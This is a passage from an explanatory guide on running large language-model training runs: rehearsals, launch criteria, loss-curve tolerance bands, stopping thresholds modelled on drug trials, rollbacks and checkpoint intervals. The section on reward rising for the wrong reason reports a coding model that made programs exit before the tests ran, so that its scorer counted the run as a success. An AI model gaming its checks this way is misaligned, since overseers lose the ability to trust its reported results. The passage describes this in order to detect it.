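NASA also rehearses the countdown with a fully fuelled rocket. In June 2022, the team rehearsing for the first Artemis Moon mission found a hydrogen leak. The team continued the countdown to 29 seconds before the simulated launch, but because of the leak it skipped a test of the hydrogen flow that cools the engines before ignition. In August, NASA called off the first launch attempt because a sensor indicated that one engine was too warm. Engineers later concluded that the sensor was probably wrong, which they might have learned in June if they had completed the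 rehearsal.

A readiness review can fail to stop an unsafe launch. In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger passed its flight readiness review, then broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber rings that sealed it had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had found damaged rings after earlier flights. NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launch in 1985, but waived that constraint for one flight after another.

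The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which the joint had flown. NASA's booster managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection. The launch commit criteria allowed air temperatures down to 31°F (−1°C), so they didn't stop the countdown either.

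A company that copies the review should therefore add two rules. A waiver should expire after one run unless new evidence supports it, and an objection should go straight to the person who makes the final decision. That person should also ask for evidence that the system is ready, rather than expect engineers to prove that it will fail, as those at Thiokol had to do for the joint.

### Testing changes and freezing the configuration

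*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, sets a strict rule that nothing should be changed in the design phase without testing that it helps. The team tests one change at a time against a working baseline. If the change improves a skill the team wants, or saves time or memory without too much harm elsewhere, the team adds it to the baseline and tests the next change against that. If there is compute to spare, the team can also remove each change in turn from the finished recipe to check that it still helps.

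Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes the same method for a much larger model, with a trillion parameters, about 35 billion of them used for each token. The company tested changes on a ladder of model sizes, because changes that help a small model often help a larger one less. For each change, it calculated how much compute the old recipe would need to match the new one's loss. The result could depend on whether the team measured compute by arithmetic or by time. One candidate layout saved 3% of the arithmetic, but on Microsoft's machines the existing layout reached the same loss in 18% less time.

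Once the recipe is complete, the team should freeze it, as chip designers freeze their code, and accept only bug fixes, each with its own test. Foreman's team merged outside updates into its training code 46 times in seven weeks. After a merge, it ran 50 training steps and required the loss, the size of the gradients (the corrections to the weights) and the peak memory use to match an earlier run exactly. Microsoft AI also compares checksums of the weights, and accepts slower training so that its runs are repeatable to the last bit. An exact match is good evidence that an update changed nothing, but it can't reveal a fault that was in the code from the start.

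The team behind OPT-175B, an open model that Meta released in 2022, lost some of its early tuning runs to a fault of this kind. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the team later found a bug in its tensor parallelism, the code that splits individual weight matrices among processors. The notes recommend doing a calculation in two ways that should give the same answer and comparing the results. For tensor parallelism, a team can train a small model with and without the splitting and compare the losses, which takes a few processors and very little time. Hugging Face also found a subtle bug in its tensor parallelism, and restarted a SmolLM3 run after a trillion tokens.

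*OPT* (2022) reports that the team repeatedly changed settings during the main OPT-175B run, lowering the learning rate when the loss diverged and cutting the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3. Microsoft AI, by contrast, trained on 30 trillion tokens without changing the configuration by hand or skipping any data, and several early jumps in the loss corrected themselves. The frozen configuration probably accounts for only part of the run's success, since Microsoft had four more years of published experience to draw on and had already trained a smaller predecessor on the same number of tokens.

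### Rehearsing on the full cluster

Before a full-size rehearsal, the team has to find the bad machines. Microsoft AI tests each machine alone, then the machines in each rack together, then the network between racks. It found several racks with fewer than 16 of the usual 18 machines healthy and kept those racks out of large runs. A repaired machine has to pass the same tests again.

The rehearsal then runs the real configuration on the real data for a few hours, which can expose faults that no smaller test would. At Argonne, an early method of saving checkpoints in the background worked on small jobs, but on 512 or more machines it competed with training for the network and brought the whole job down. Training can also become less efficient at full size. When Microsoft AI moved from 4,096 to 8,192 processors and changed its architecture, the share of the processors' theoretical speed it used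 fell from 22% to about 16%. Engineers raised it to 20%. Without that work, the same training would have taken a quarter longer.

The learning rate may need a test at the final model size. Foreman recommends trying a range of rates in a short run before committing the full machine. When his team did this for a model with 80 billion parameters, runs with three training algorithms still failed within 14 steps, and one of those runs used about 6,100 machine-hours. He attributes the failures to the limited precision of the arithmetic at that model's width, a problem that hadn't appeared in smaller models. He recommends raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and limiting the size of the gradients.

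Restarting needs its own test because a large run will restart often. Foreman cites 419 failures in 54 days during the training of Llama 3 on 16,000 processors, or about one every three hours. During the rehearsal, the team should kill a machine and let the run resume from a checkpoint. It can then compare the loss on the repeated steps with the original values, as Microsoft AI does after its restarts. Any difference may mean the checkpoint left something out, such as the run's position in the training data.

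The evaluation code needs a test too. The team can run it on an older model with known scores before the launch. Otherwise, if the new model scores badly, the team won't know whether the problem is in the model or the evaluation code.

Preparation of this kind seems to have helped the team behind Salamandra, a family of open models trained on a new cluster not yet in regular service. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that most interruptions came from hardware, because the team had already dealt with software bugs in preliminary tests. But a checklist won't catch everything. *The Smol Training Playbook* includes a checklist for the hours before launch, then describes unexplained drops in training speed after launch.

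A rehearsal is cheap compared with the run. If a run costs $200 million and lasts 90 days, each day costs about $2.2 million, and a 12-hour rehearsal costs $1.1 million. If a fault at full scale would waste ten days, or $22 million, before anyone found and repaired it, the rehearsal is worth its cost when it has more than a 5% chance of preventing that loss.

The table shows one possible set of launch criteria for such a run. Its numbers are examples, and a team should set its own before the rehearsal starts.

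| Check | Condition for launch | Who can hold the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelism code | A small model reaches the same loss split and whole, apart from rounding | Training-code lead |
| Frozen configuration | A 50-step test matches the reference exactly | Training-code lead |
| Data | Files match the frozen plan and contain no test questions | Data lead |
| Machines | Every machine passes alone, in its rack and across the network; 2% spares are ready | Cluster lead |
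| 12-hour rehearsal | Speed is at least 95% of plan and every checkpoint is complete | Cluster lead |
| Restart | The run resumes without help after a machine dies and repeats its earlier losses | Cluster lead |
| Evaluation code | An older model gets its known scores | Evaluation lead |

One manager should decide whether to launch, and each lead should be able to delay the launch based on evidence from their own area. If the manager overrules a lead, both should put their reasons in writing, and the executive who committed the cluster should read them before the launch. These rules matter because idle machines create pressure to launch. The OPT-175B team estimated in its logbook that leaving its roughly 1,000 processors idle cost $2,500 an hour. In the $200 million example, the cost would be about $93,000 an hour. A lead with doubts would find it hard to ask for another day at that cost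 unless the company had agreed beforehand which faults justify a delay.

### When to bundle untested changes

Suppose a team adds ten untested changes to a run, and each has a 98% chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten work is 0.98^10, or about 82%. For twenty changes it is 67%. The chance is higher if the same mistake would spoil several changes at once, because failures then tend to occur together. But changes that work alone can also clash, which lowers the chance. Microsoft AI found, for example, that the best way to share tokens among the parts of its model could depend on how many tokens each part was allowed to accept. If each of the 45 pairs among ten changes has a 0.5% chance of clashing, the chance of a clean run falls from 82% to 65%.

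Some researchers accept such odds in what they call a "yolo run", from "you only live once". Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, described it in 2024 as building an ambitious new model without first testing each component, and choosing many of the settings by intuition. Nathan Lambert, who has led the training of open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that managing these runs well is a coveted skill. He notes that a company has only a few large pretraining runs a year and must fit its improvements into them. A change that isn't ready for one run may wait months for the next. He also advises teams to expect failed runs and not overreact to them.

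Teams also have technical reasons to bundle changes. If two changes help only in combination, a team that tests them one at a time will reject both. Other effects appear only in large models, so small tests can't detect them. But Lambert also warns against leaders who impose a technical choice that experiments don't support. He writes that these orders sometimes succeed because so many techniques work, but that they set a bad precedent.

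A team can often keep most of the speed of a bold run by testing the whole bundle in one intermediate run. In the $200 million example, testing ten changes separately at $2 million each would cost $20 million. If a failed run wastes $40 million even with rollback, an 18% chance of failure gives the untested bundle an expected loss of about $7 million, so separate tests would cost more than they could save. A single combined test costs $2 million. If it fails because of one bad change, the team can find that change by repeatedly testing half of the remaining suspects, which takes at most four more runs. Including these extra runs, the average cost is about $3.5 million. However, good changes can hide a bad one in a combined test, and the team may carry the bad change into later models without noticing.

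Skipping even the combined test makes sense when a failure would show up early and waste little, or when other developers have already used the same changes together at a similar size. It makes less sense when the changes, such as new parallelism code or a new way of filtering data, could cause faults that are hard to notice. Changes to the barriers and monitoring around a model that uses tools during RL should never go untested, because the model could cause harm outside the company that a second run wouldn't undo.

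## Reading the loss curve while the run is under way

After launch, engineers watch a dashboard that updates at every training step, and the most important figure on it is the training loss. Every few hours they also measure held-out loss, which is the loss on text the model never trains on. As long as the model trains on each document only once, the two losses should fall together. If the training loss falls faster, the model may be memorising text that recurs in its data.

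Engineers also track the gradient norm, the size of the correction at each step, and the parameter norm, the overall size of the weights. *K2-V2* (2025), a technical report on an open model with 70 billion parameters, describes a problem that the parameter norm revealed. Near the end of pretraining, once the learning rate had fallen below 1.5 × 10^-6, the norm stopped changing. The team suspected that the corrections had become too small for the computer's arithmetic to register, so it kept the learning rate from falling to zero.

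Throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, shows how well the machines are working. If a failing network halves it, the loss curve plotted by step looks the same, but each step takes twice as long and so costs twice as much. The team also runs benchmarks on checkpoints every few hours or days to measure what the model can do.

Nobody can watch all these curves constantly, so software triggers alarms. K2-V2's system reports a jump in loss when the lowest loss in a window of recent steps is above one limit and the highest is above a second, higher limit. A sensitive setting sends engineers a message, and a stricter one automatically restarts training from a checkpoint.

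Suppose the loss is normally about 1.95 and the limits are 2.05 and 2.5. A one-step jump to 4.0 raises no alarm, because the other losses in the window are still near 1.95. This is useful, since such jumps often correct themselves. But a slow climb to 2.1 raises no alarm either, because the loss never reaches 2.5, so the team has to know what the loss should have been to catch a slow fault.

### Why drug companies don't see interim results

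In a blinded drug trial, patients and their doctors don't know who is receiving the new drug. A data monitoring committee of experts independent of the trial's sponsor examines the results as they accumulate and recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the committee is often the only group that can see the results for each treatment separately. US rules require a committee only for some emergency trials conducted without individual consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one when patients risk death or serious harm.

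Blinding protects a trial from bias by the people running it. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) warned that investigators who repeatedly see interim results may react to differences that are interesting but not statistically significant. A doctor who hears that the new drug is ahead may stop enrolling patients who could be given the old one, or may judge a borderline symptom differently. The results would then partly reflect what doctors expected. A sponsor that saw the results could also change the trial's main outcome to one that looked more favourable.

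Looking at the loss during pretraining doesn't change it, so there is little reason to hide the curve from engineers, and doing so would delay repairs. But a team that sees everything can choose which benchmark to emphasise, or decide after a bad week that the run needs one more week to recover. The practical answer is to let the team see the results but settle the rules for interpreting them before launch.

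### The problem of repeated looks

Suppose a trial compares two equally good drugs and tests the difference at the 5% level. A single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning a significant difference that arose by chance. If the investigators test repeatedly and stop at the first significant result, that probability rises. Pocock calculated that it reaches about 14% with five equally spaced tests, 19% with ten and 53% with a thousand.

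If the five looks were independent, the probability would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The actual probability is lower because each look includes the patients from earlier looks. If each look adds the same number of new patients, the test statistics at looks j and k have a correlation of √(j/k). For the fourth and fifth looks this is √0.8, or about 0.89, so the fifth look adds little to the chance of error.

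The usual correction is to require stronger evidence at each look. With five looks, a significance level of 1.58% at each keeps the overall probability of a false positive at 5%. Pocock applied this rule to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the first look, tumours had shrunk in 21% of patients in one group and 45% in the other. By the third look, the rates were 45% and 47%. At the last look, the difference was significant at the 5% level but not at 1.58%, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive.

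Statisticians have since developed other boundaries. Some require especially strong evidence at early looks, and others indicate when a trial is so unlikely to succeed that it should end. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* advises investigators to specify these boundaries before the trial starts.

A training team can't simply adopt these boundaries. A trial assigns patients to groups at random, so statisticians can calculate how often chance would produce a given difference. A company trains only one copy of its largest model, so it has no control group and compares the run with a forecast instead. That forecast can be wrong in the same direction throughout the run. If it is 0.02 too low, the loss of a healthy run will stay above it however many readings the team takes.

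Successive loss readings are also much more strongly correlated than the interim looks in a drug trial, because they come from almost the same weights. A thousand readings from neighbouring steps may reveal little more about a slow fault than a handful would, so correcting for a thousand looks would make the alarm far too insensitive.

### Setting a tolerance band

A team can instead draw a tolerance band around the loss it expects at each point in the run. The scaling law forecasts only the final loss, so the team also needs the usual shape of the curve. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, obtained this shape from smaller models. They divided the loss throughout each run by the run's final loss, then plotted it against the share of training completed. The curves for models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters nearly coincided when the models had the same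 learning-rate schedule, number of tokens per parameter and optimiser timescale (a setting that determines how many past updates the weights average over).

The shared curve exposed a fault in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. On the ordinary plot, even after smoothing, the loss began to rise only after 90% of training. Comparison with the curve from a model with 500 million parameters showed that the loss had gone wrong near 60%, when the team restarted the job under a new allocation of computers. The timing helped the researchers find a numerical error in the code that calculated the loss. The error occurred only when each processor handled certain amounts of data at once. In a 90-day run costing $200 million, training from 60% to 90% would take 27 days and cost $60 million in computing.

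The intermediate run described earlier can provide a reference curve if both runs use the same recipe. The large run's final loss is unknown while it is under way, so Bergsma and colleagues scaled its curve to best match the reference between 25% and 50% of training. This makes later changes in shape visible but can hide a fault that raised the whole curve from the start, so the team also has to check the curve's height against the scaling-law forecast.

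The band must be wide enough to allow for chance. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports training runs that differed only in the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. The runs' final losses had a standard deviation of 0.006. For runs like those, a band narrower than about 0.012 either way would cause many false alarms, though larger runs may vary less. The team can test a proposed band by applying it to the logs of earlier healthy runs and counting the false alarms. This test accounts for the correlations between readings that make the trial formulas unsuitable, because the logs contain them.

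Suppose the forecast final loss is 1.901, and the reference curve at 60% of training is 4% above its final value. The large run should have a loss of about 1.977 at that point. With a band of 0.015 either way, a daily average above 1.992 should trigger an investigation. An average below 1.962 should too, because an unexpectedly low loss may mean that the training data contains repeated text.

The table shows a possible plan for monitoring such a run. The limits are examples that a team would adjust using its own logs.

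| Signal | How often | Limit set before launch | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jumps in loss | Every step | Both loss limits exceeded over 50 steps | Engineer on duty |
| Loss against reference | Daily average | Outside the band for two days | Training lead |
| Held-out loss | Every six hours | Gap from training loss grows by 0.01 | Data lead |
| Gradient norm | Every step | Five times its recent median for 100 steps | Engineer on duty |
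| Throughput | Every minute | Below 90% of plan for an hour | Cluster lead |
| Benchmarks | Every 5% of training | Average of recent checkpoints is below plan by twice the usual noise | Evaluation lead |

### When a normal-looking curve is misleading

The learning-rate schedule can make a good run look bad halfway through. A high rate keeps the weights moving around, which keeps the loss higher. When the schedule lowers the rate, the loss often drops quickly. A run that lowers its rate later can therefore be behind at the midpoint and ahead at the end. Engineers should compare only runs that follow the same schedule, and compare them at the same share of their planned length.

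Other settings can also make curves cross. Bergsma and colleagues found that when runs differed in batch size (the amount of data processed in each step), the run with the lowest loss partway through often didn't finish with the lowest. The curves kept their order when the researchers adjusted another setting to hold the optimiser timescale constant. In separate tests on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, choosing the run with the lowest current loss was unreliable, but using small runs to predict the final losses gave an almost optimal choice after 30% of training.

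Some faults affect the weights well before they affect the loss. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a run with a deliberately introduced fault. The pattern of weight updates changed about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and gradient norm were still falling. This is promising evidence for monitoring the updates directly, but it comes from one run in which the researchers knew there was a fault.

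Hardware can also produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, Google wrote that it expected such errors to affect training every week or two. A wrong number may cause a visible jump in loss or damage some weights unnoticed. Engineers can look for a faulty processor by repeating a calculation on another machine and comparing the answers. This is easier if the training code gives identical results every time.

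Even when the loss is measured correctly, it may not show that a model's abilities have suffered. *K2-V2* reports that wide spikes in loss sometimes hurt the model's later performance on tasks, so the team rolled them back. SmolLM3's loss fell normally despite the parallelism bug, which Hugging Face found because the model's benchmark scores lagged behind those of a smaller, older model at the same stage of training.

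### How noisy are benchmark scores?

Benchmark scores can reveal problems like these, but they also vary by chance. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this matters for decisions, using several hundred language models and 30 benchmarks. It defines a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, and its signal as the difference between the best and worst scores among models trained with similar compute. Each is divided by the average of the scores used to calculate it.

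In one study, scores on the ARC Challenge science questions varied by 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. The researchers also trained 20 versions of a model that size, varying the random initialisation in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more from one checkpoint to the next also tended to vary more between these versions. A company that can't afford a second run can therefore use a single run to estimate roughly how much chance affects a benchmark score.

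To test the effect on decisions, the researchers used models trained on 25 different collections of text. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model (60 to 750 million parameters) also produced the better model at one billion parameters. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often the small and large models agreed, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise predicted this on its own.

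Averaging scores over several checkpoints modestly raised the share of correct choices, from 68.9% to 71.3%, when the researchers ranked models by their average across all 30 benchmarks. Smoothing scores over time also made it easier to predict, at almost every point in training, which of two unfinished models would finish ahead.

Changing the measure often helped much more. Many benchmarks count only whether the model's final answer is right, so small models may all score close to zero. Heineman and colleagues instead measured the probability a model gave to the text of the correct answer. On the Minerva MATH benchmark, this raised the share of correct choices from 51%, about chance, to 90%. The share rose on 90% of benchmarks. But a model can give a correct solution a high probability without being able to produce it reliably, so a company that needs to know whether a model can do a task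 must still have the model attempt it.

Noise also makes the best checkpoint's score misleading. If the scores of ten checkpoints vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the model isn't improving, the highest score will on average be about 0.8 points above the true level. A team that keeps testing checkpoints until it sees a good score makes the same mistake as drug trial investigators who check interim results repeatedly without adjusting for it. The team can avoid this by deciding in advance which checkpoints to test and averaging their scores.

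### When reward rises for the wrong reason

In RL, engineers watch the reward, which depends on a scorer, such as software tests or a model that grades answers. If the scorer has a weakness, training can strengthen behaviour that exploits it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a coding model that learned to make programs exit before all the tests had run, which the scorer counted as success. Engineers couldn't have distinguished this from better programming by looking at the reward curve alone.

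Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this problem in a simplified setting. They used one large scoring model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller scorers to imitate it. They then trained language models to please the smaller scorers. As training continued, the large scorer's rating followed approximately

true score = d(α − β ln d)

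where d measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The true score rises at first, reaches a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and then falls. The imitation scorer's rating can continue to rise after that peak. The result is clean partly because the researchers defined the large scorer as correct, whereas a company has no perfect scorer with which to find the peak.

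A company can still use a second scorer that plays no part in training, and have people read a fixed number of randomly chosen attempts. If 2% of rewarded attempts exploit the scorer used in training, reading 150 randomly chosen rewarded attempts gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit, provided the reader recognises it. The team should investigate if the reward rises while the second scorer's score stays flat. An agent that uses tools also needs monitoring for harmful actions, even when its reward is accurate.

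### Forecasting the rest of a run from its log

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether language models can predict how training runs will turn out. It contains 682 real runs, with 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and RL, and 232 that members of the public uploaded. A forecaster is given the first 20% of a run's curve, its settings, a description and some of its code, then predicts the curve's value at eight later points, from 30% of the run to the end.

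The researchers compared 11 language models with 8 other forecasting methods. They scored each forecast against the assumption that the curve would stay at its last observed value. A skill score of 0 means the forecast was no better than that assumption, and 1 means it was perfect. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, and LC-PFN, a curve-fitting method that uses only the numbers.

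| Type of run | Claude Opus 5 | LC-PFN |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| RL | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Public uploads | 0.31 | 0.07 |

A language model adds little to forecasts of a smooth pretraining curve, because curve fitting already works well. It adds more in RL, where reading the run's description and code helps. But the forecast target is the logged metric, so an accurate forecast of reward doesn't show whether the model being trained has learned the intended skill. Publicly uploaded runs were hard to forecast mainly because their owners had recorded so few readings.

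Descriptions of a run were especially useful when a change had not yet affected the curve. One test used pairs of small training runs, and one run in each pair stopped updating some of its weights after the observed period. When told about this change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 identified the better run in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead so far was right only 46% of the time. Seeing similar past runs also helped, reducing GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39% in a separate test, so a company has good reason to keep detailed logs along with the settings and code.

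The forecasters were much worse at warning of failure. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones. When failure was 2% of the planned budget away, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more realistic test allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The best monitor used ordinary statistics from the loss curve and caught 41% of failures, and language models did no better. These results exclude one monitor based on the same quantity the researchers had used to label many of the failures.

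Such a warning is too weak to justify ending an expensive run, but it may justify a short pause. Suppose a run has a 20% chance of being bad, with $200 million at stake if it is bad and $300 million if it is good. By the earlier formula for when a check pays, a monitor that catches 41% of bad runs and falsely stops 20% of good ones saves about $16 million and loses $48 million on average. If rollback reduces the stakes to $40 million and $10 million, the monitor saves about $3.3 million and loses $1.6 million, so it is worth using if it costs less than $1.7 million. These failure rates come from public runs and could differ for a company with better logs.

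### Replacing review dates with thresholds and an independent reader

Continuous monitoring makes scheduled interim reviews of the loss largely redundant. If managers review a 90-day run every 30 days, a fault that starts at a random time will continue for 15 days on average before the next review. In the $200 million example, that is $33 million of computing. Software can compare the loss with its tolerance band every day, or every hour for larger faults, and call a review when one is needed. Benchmarks and samples of RL attempts still need a schedule, because they provide no information until somebody runs or reads them.

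Watching a run continuously doesn't ensure that anyone will stop it. In Pocock's survey of cancer trials, 33 of 40 had examined their interim results, but 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had none. Training teams also have strong reasons to continue. They have spent months preparing, their colleagues are waiting for the model, and there is nearly always a plausible explanation for a bad reading. A stopping threshold is a value or event, fixed in advance, that requires the team to pause or end a run. Once it is reached, somebody has to justify continuing.

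Someone with no stake in the run should watch the same dashboard and be alerted whenever a threshold is breached. A full committee would often be too slow. The FDA makes a similar point about short drug trials and suggests independent monitors as one way to act faster. For a training run, the monitor could be an experienced engineer from another team whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch date. Three months of that engineer's pay would be about the cost of running the cluster for a few hours. Like a trial committee, the monitor would make recommendations and leave the decision to the company. But those recommendations should go directly to the executive who committed the cluster, and the training team shouldn't be able to change a threshold during the run without the monitor's written opinion.

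## Returning to a checkpoint or stopping the run

When a run reaches a stopping threshold and pauses, the team can resume from the latest checkpoint, roll back to an earlier one, restart from the beginning, or abandon the run and use the cluster for something else. Resuming or rolling back usually wastes little time or compute, which is the best reason for a training team to have fewer formal gates than a drug company or a space agency. The strength of that reason depends on what a checkpoint can restore.

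### What a checkpoint contains

The table lists what Microsoft AI saves in each checkpoint of its trillion-parameter model, with the likely effect of leaving each item out.

| Saved item | What it does | Effect if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's output | The team has to start again |
| Optimizer state | Keeps running averages of recent corrections to each weight, which set the size of the next one | The first corrections may be the wrong size |
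| Data position | Records which text the model has read | The run repeats or skips text |
| Random state | Determines random choices, such as which values to drop at a step | The repeated steps don't match the original |
| Scaling history | Records recent extreme values, so that the software can fit numbers into an 8-bit format | Rounding errors grow until the software rebuilds it |

Teams sometimes discard part of this state on purpose. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes changing the training data almost halfway through pretraining the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. The team kept the weights, discarded the optimizer state, and raised the learning rate from near zero over the next 1,000 steps to let the model settle.

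### Rolling back after a loss spike

To roll back a run, engineers stop the job and search the log for the first abnormal step. They then load a checkpoint from before that step onto healthy machines. They usually have to change something before restarting, because repeating every calculation exactly would also repeat the fault. They may fix a bug, replace a machine, lower the learning rate or skip some data. After restarting, they compare the repeated steps with the old log and watch closely as the run passes the point where the trouble began.

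The best-known example is PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google described in 2022. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that PaLM's loss spiked about 20 times and that the team returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike. Google then skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the loss didn't spike again at the same point. When Google trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, no spike occurred, so the cause seems to have been the combination of those batches with the model's state at that moment, and probably not the text alone.

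Skipping data may only postpone the problem. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes a test in which software automatically skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average, and restored the earlier optimizer state. More spikes followed, and the researchers concluded that the instability was in the weights and optimizer state. The models tested were much smaller than PaLM, so the result may not hold at that size.

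Near step 199,555, the loss of the largest K2-Horizon model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, but in five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, the loss spiked again within a few steps. The checkpoint itself was apparently already unstable. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but more spikes followed about 1,000 steps later. The run then resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to 500 steps earlier solved the problem. The team had deliberately set no limit on these attempts so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, but a limit of three would have brought the engineer in sooner.

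The team rolled this model back 40 times during pretraining. The longest rollback was 4,217 steps, or 0.9% of the run. In the earlier $200 million example, a rollback of that length would waste about $1.9 million.

### Runs that needed no rollback

Some developers report that they avoided rollbacks altogether. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, wrote in 2024 that its V3 model had no irrecoverable loss spikes and needed no rollbacks during training on 14.8 trillion tokens. It did most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format but kept sensitive calculations at higher precision, which it credited with keeping training stable. In 2025, Moonshot AI, also in China, reported that its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 had trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single spike. It credited a method that shrinks certain weights whenever the attention scores they produce grow too large. (Attention scores determine how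 strongly the model connects one token with another.)

The early spikes in Microsoft AI's 2026 run corrected themselves. They mostly affected programming data and occurred when the model sent too many tokens to a few of its specialised parts.

K2-Horizon shows that such stability is still not guaranteed. Four of its six models needed at most 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps, but the largest needed 13.8 in the first phase of pretraining. In that phase, 69% of the spikes occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded. A loss curve that shows only the path to the final model can therefore omit many of the spikes. The public record is probably also biased towards successful runs, because companies rarely publish technical reports on models they abandon.

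### When to ignore a spike

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a 2026 paper on the mathematics of training, uses a simple model to explain why a loss spike can end by itself. The model behaves like a ball in a channel whose walls are steep at one end and gentle at the other. At the steep end, each step overshoots the floor and carries the ball higher up the opposite wall, so the loss rises. The bouncing also moves the ball towards the gentle end, where the steps stop overshooting and the ball settles. In the paper's example, the loss rises tenfold within two steps before it recovers.

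A brief loss spike may do no lasting damage. *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on models trained on biological data and text, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found essentially the same loss on held-out data, so a rollback would have wasted computing time. Longer spikes can be more serious. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, notes that long spikes sometimes pushed benchmark scores close to those of random guessing. The Ling team avoided a rollback by using software that skipped the update during a spike and returned the same data to later batches at random.

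A sudden drop in benchmark scores can also be a false alarm. During a later phase of training, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model lost about 28 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another, with no spike in the loss. Both scores recovered by the next checkpoint tested. Rolling back after one bad score would have discarded good training, so it is better to require a second bad result from a later checkpoint before rolling back.

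The timing of spikes depends partly on the training method, so a team shouldn't relax its monitoring just because a run is well advanced. In *K2-V2*, most spikes came in the first 40% of training, compared with only 52% in the most similar K2-Horizon model. The K2-Horizon team suspects the difference arose because it kept the learning rate at its peak, whereas the earlier team lowered it gradually.

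### How often to save

Most restarts follow machine failures. Llama 3's training run had 419 failures in 54 days, as mentioned earlier, or about one every 3.1 hours. Hardware caused 78% of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *TrainMover* (2024) gives an average of 2.7 hours between failures. This is closer to the average of about 2.8 hours for all 466 interruptions, including planned ones, counted in *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

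If a team saves too rarely, each failure destroys a lot of work. If it saves too often, the saves themselves take up too much time. Let s be the time training stops for each save, t the interval between saves, and M the average time between failures. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so the fraction of time lost is approximately

s/t + t/(2M)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the Young–Daly rule:

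t = √(2 × s × M)

With s at one minute and M at 186 minutes, the best interval is about 19 minutes. Saving then takes about 5% of the time, and repeating lost work takes another 5%. Saving every five minutes would raise the total loss to about 21%, and saving every hour to about 18%. TrainMover also cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 processors, for which the rule gives an interval of 31 minutes.

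To save checkpoints faster, Microsoft AI copies the state from the processors into ordinary memory, and a separate program then writes it to storage while training continues. If this reduced the pause from one minute to five seconds, the best interval between checkpoints would be five to six minutes, and the total loss would fall from about 10% to 3%. In a $200 million run, that would be worth about $15 million.

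The formula leaves out the time needed to notice a failure and restart. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of software that shorten that time on the Argonne cluster. One restarts a stalled program, another replaces a bad machine, and the third resubmits the whole job. In May 2026, a run stopped producing output at step 37 without reporting an error. The software ended the run after 30 minutes without output, replaced a machine and relaunched the run within seconds.

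Automation of this kind has made frequent failures tolerable. Foreman and colleagues count 35 manual restarts in two months of training OPT-175B on about 1,000 processors. Llama 3 used about 16 times as many processors, yet Meta's engineers had to make only three significant interventions in 54 days, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. More than 90% of the time went to useful training. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 processors. A gate that required a manager's approval for each restart would undo most of this gain.

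The Young–Daly rule applies to failures the team notices at once. For a hidden fault, how far back the saved copies go matters more. The K2-Horizon team saved every 250 steps and deleted most old checkpoints, but usually kept one from every 5,000 steps (about 1% of the run). Keeping old checkpoints is cheap. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the weights and two running averages take up 4.8 terabytes at four bytes per number. Ninety daily copies would need 432 terabytes, which would cost about $11,000 a month at $25 per terabyte.

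### What rollback can't restore

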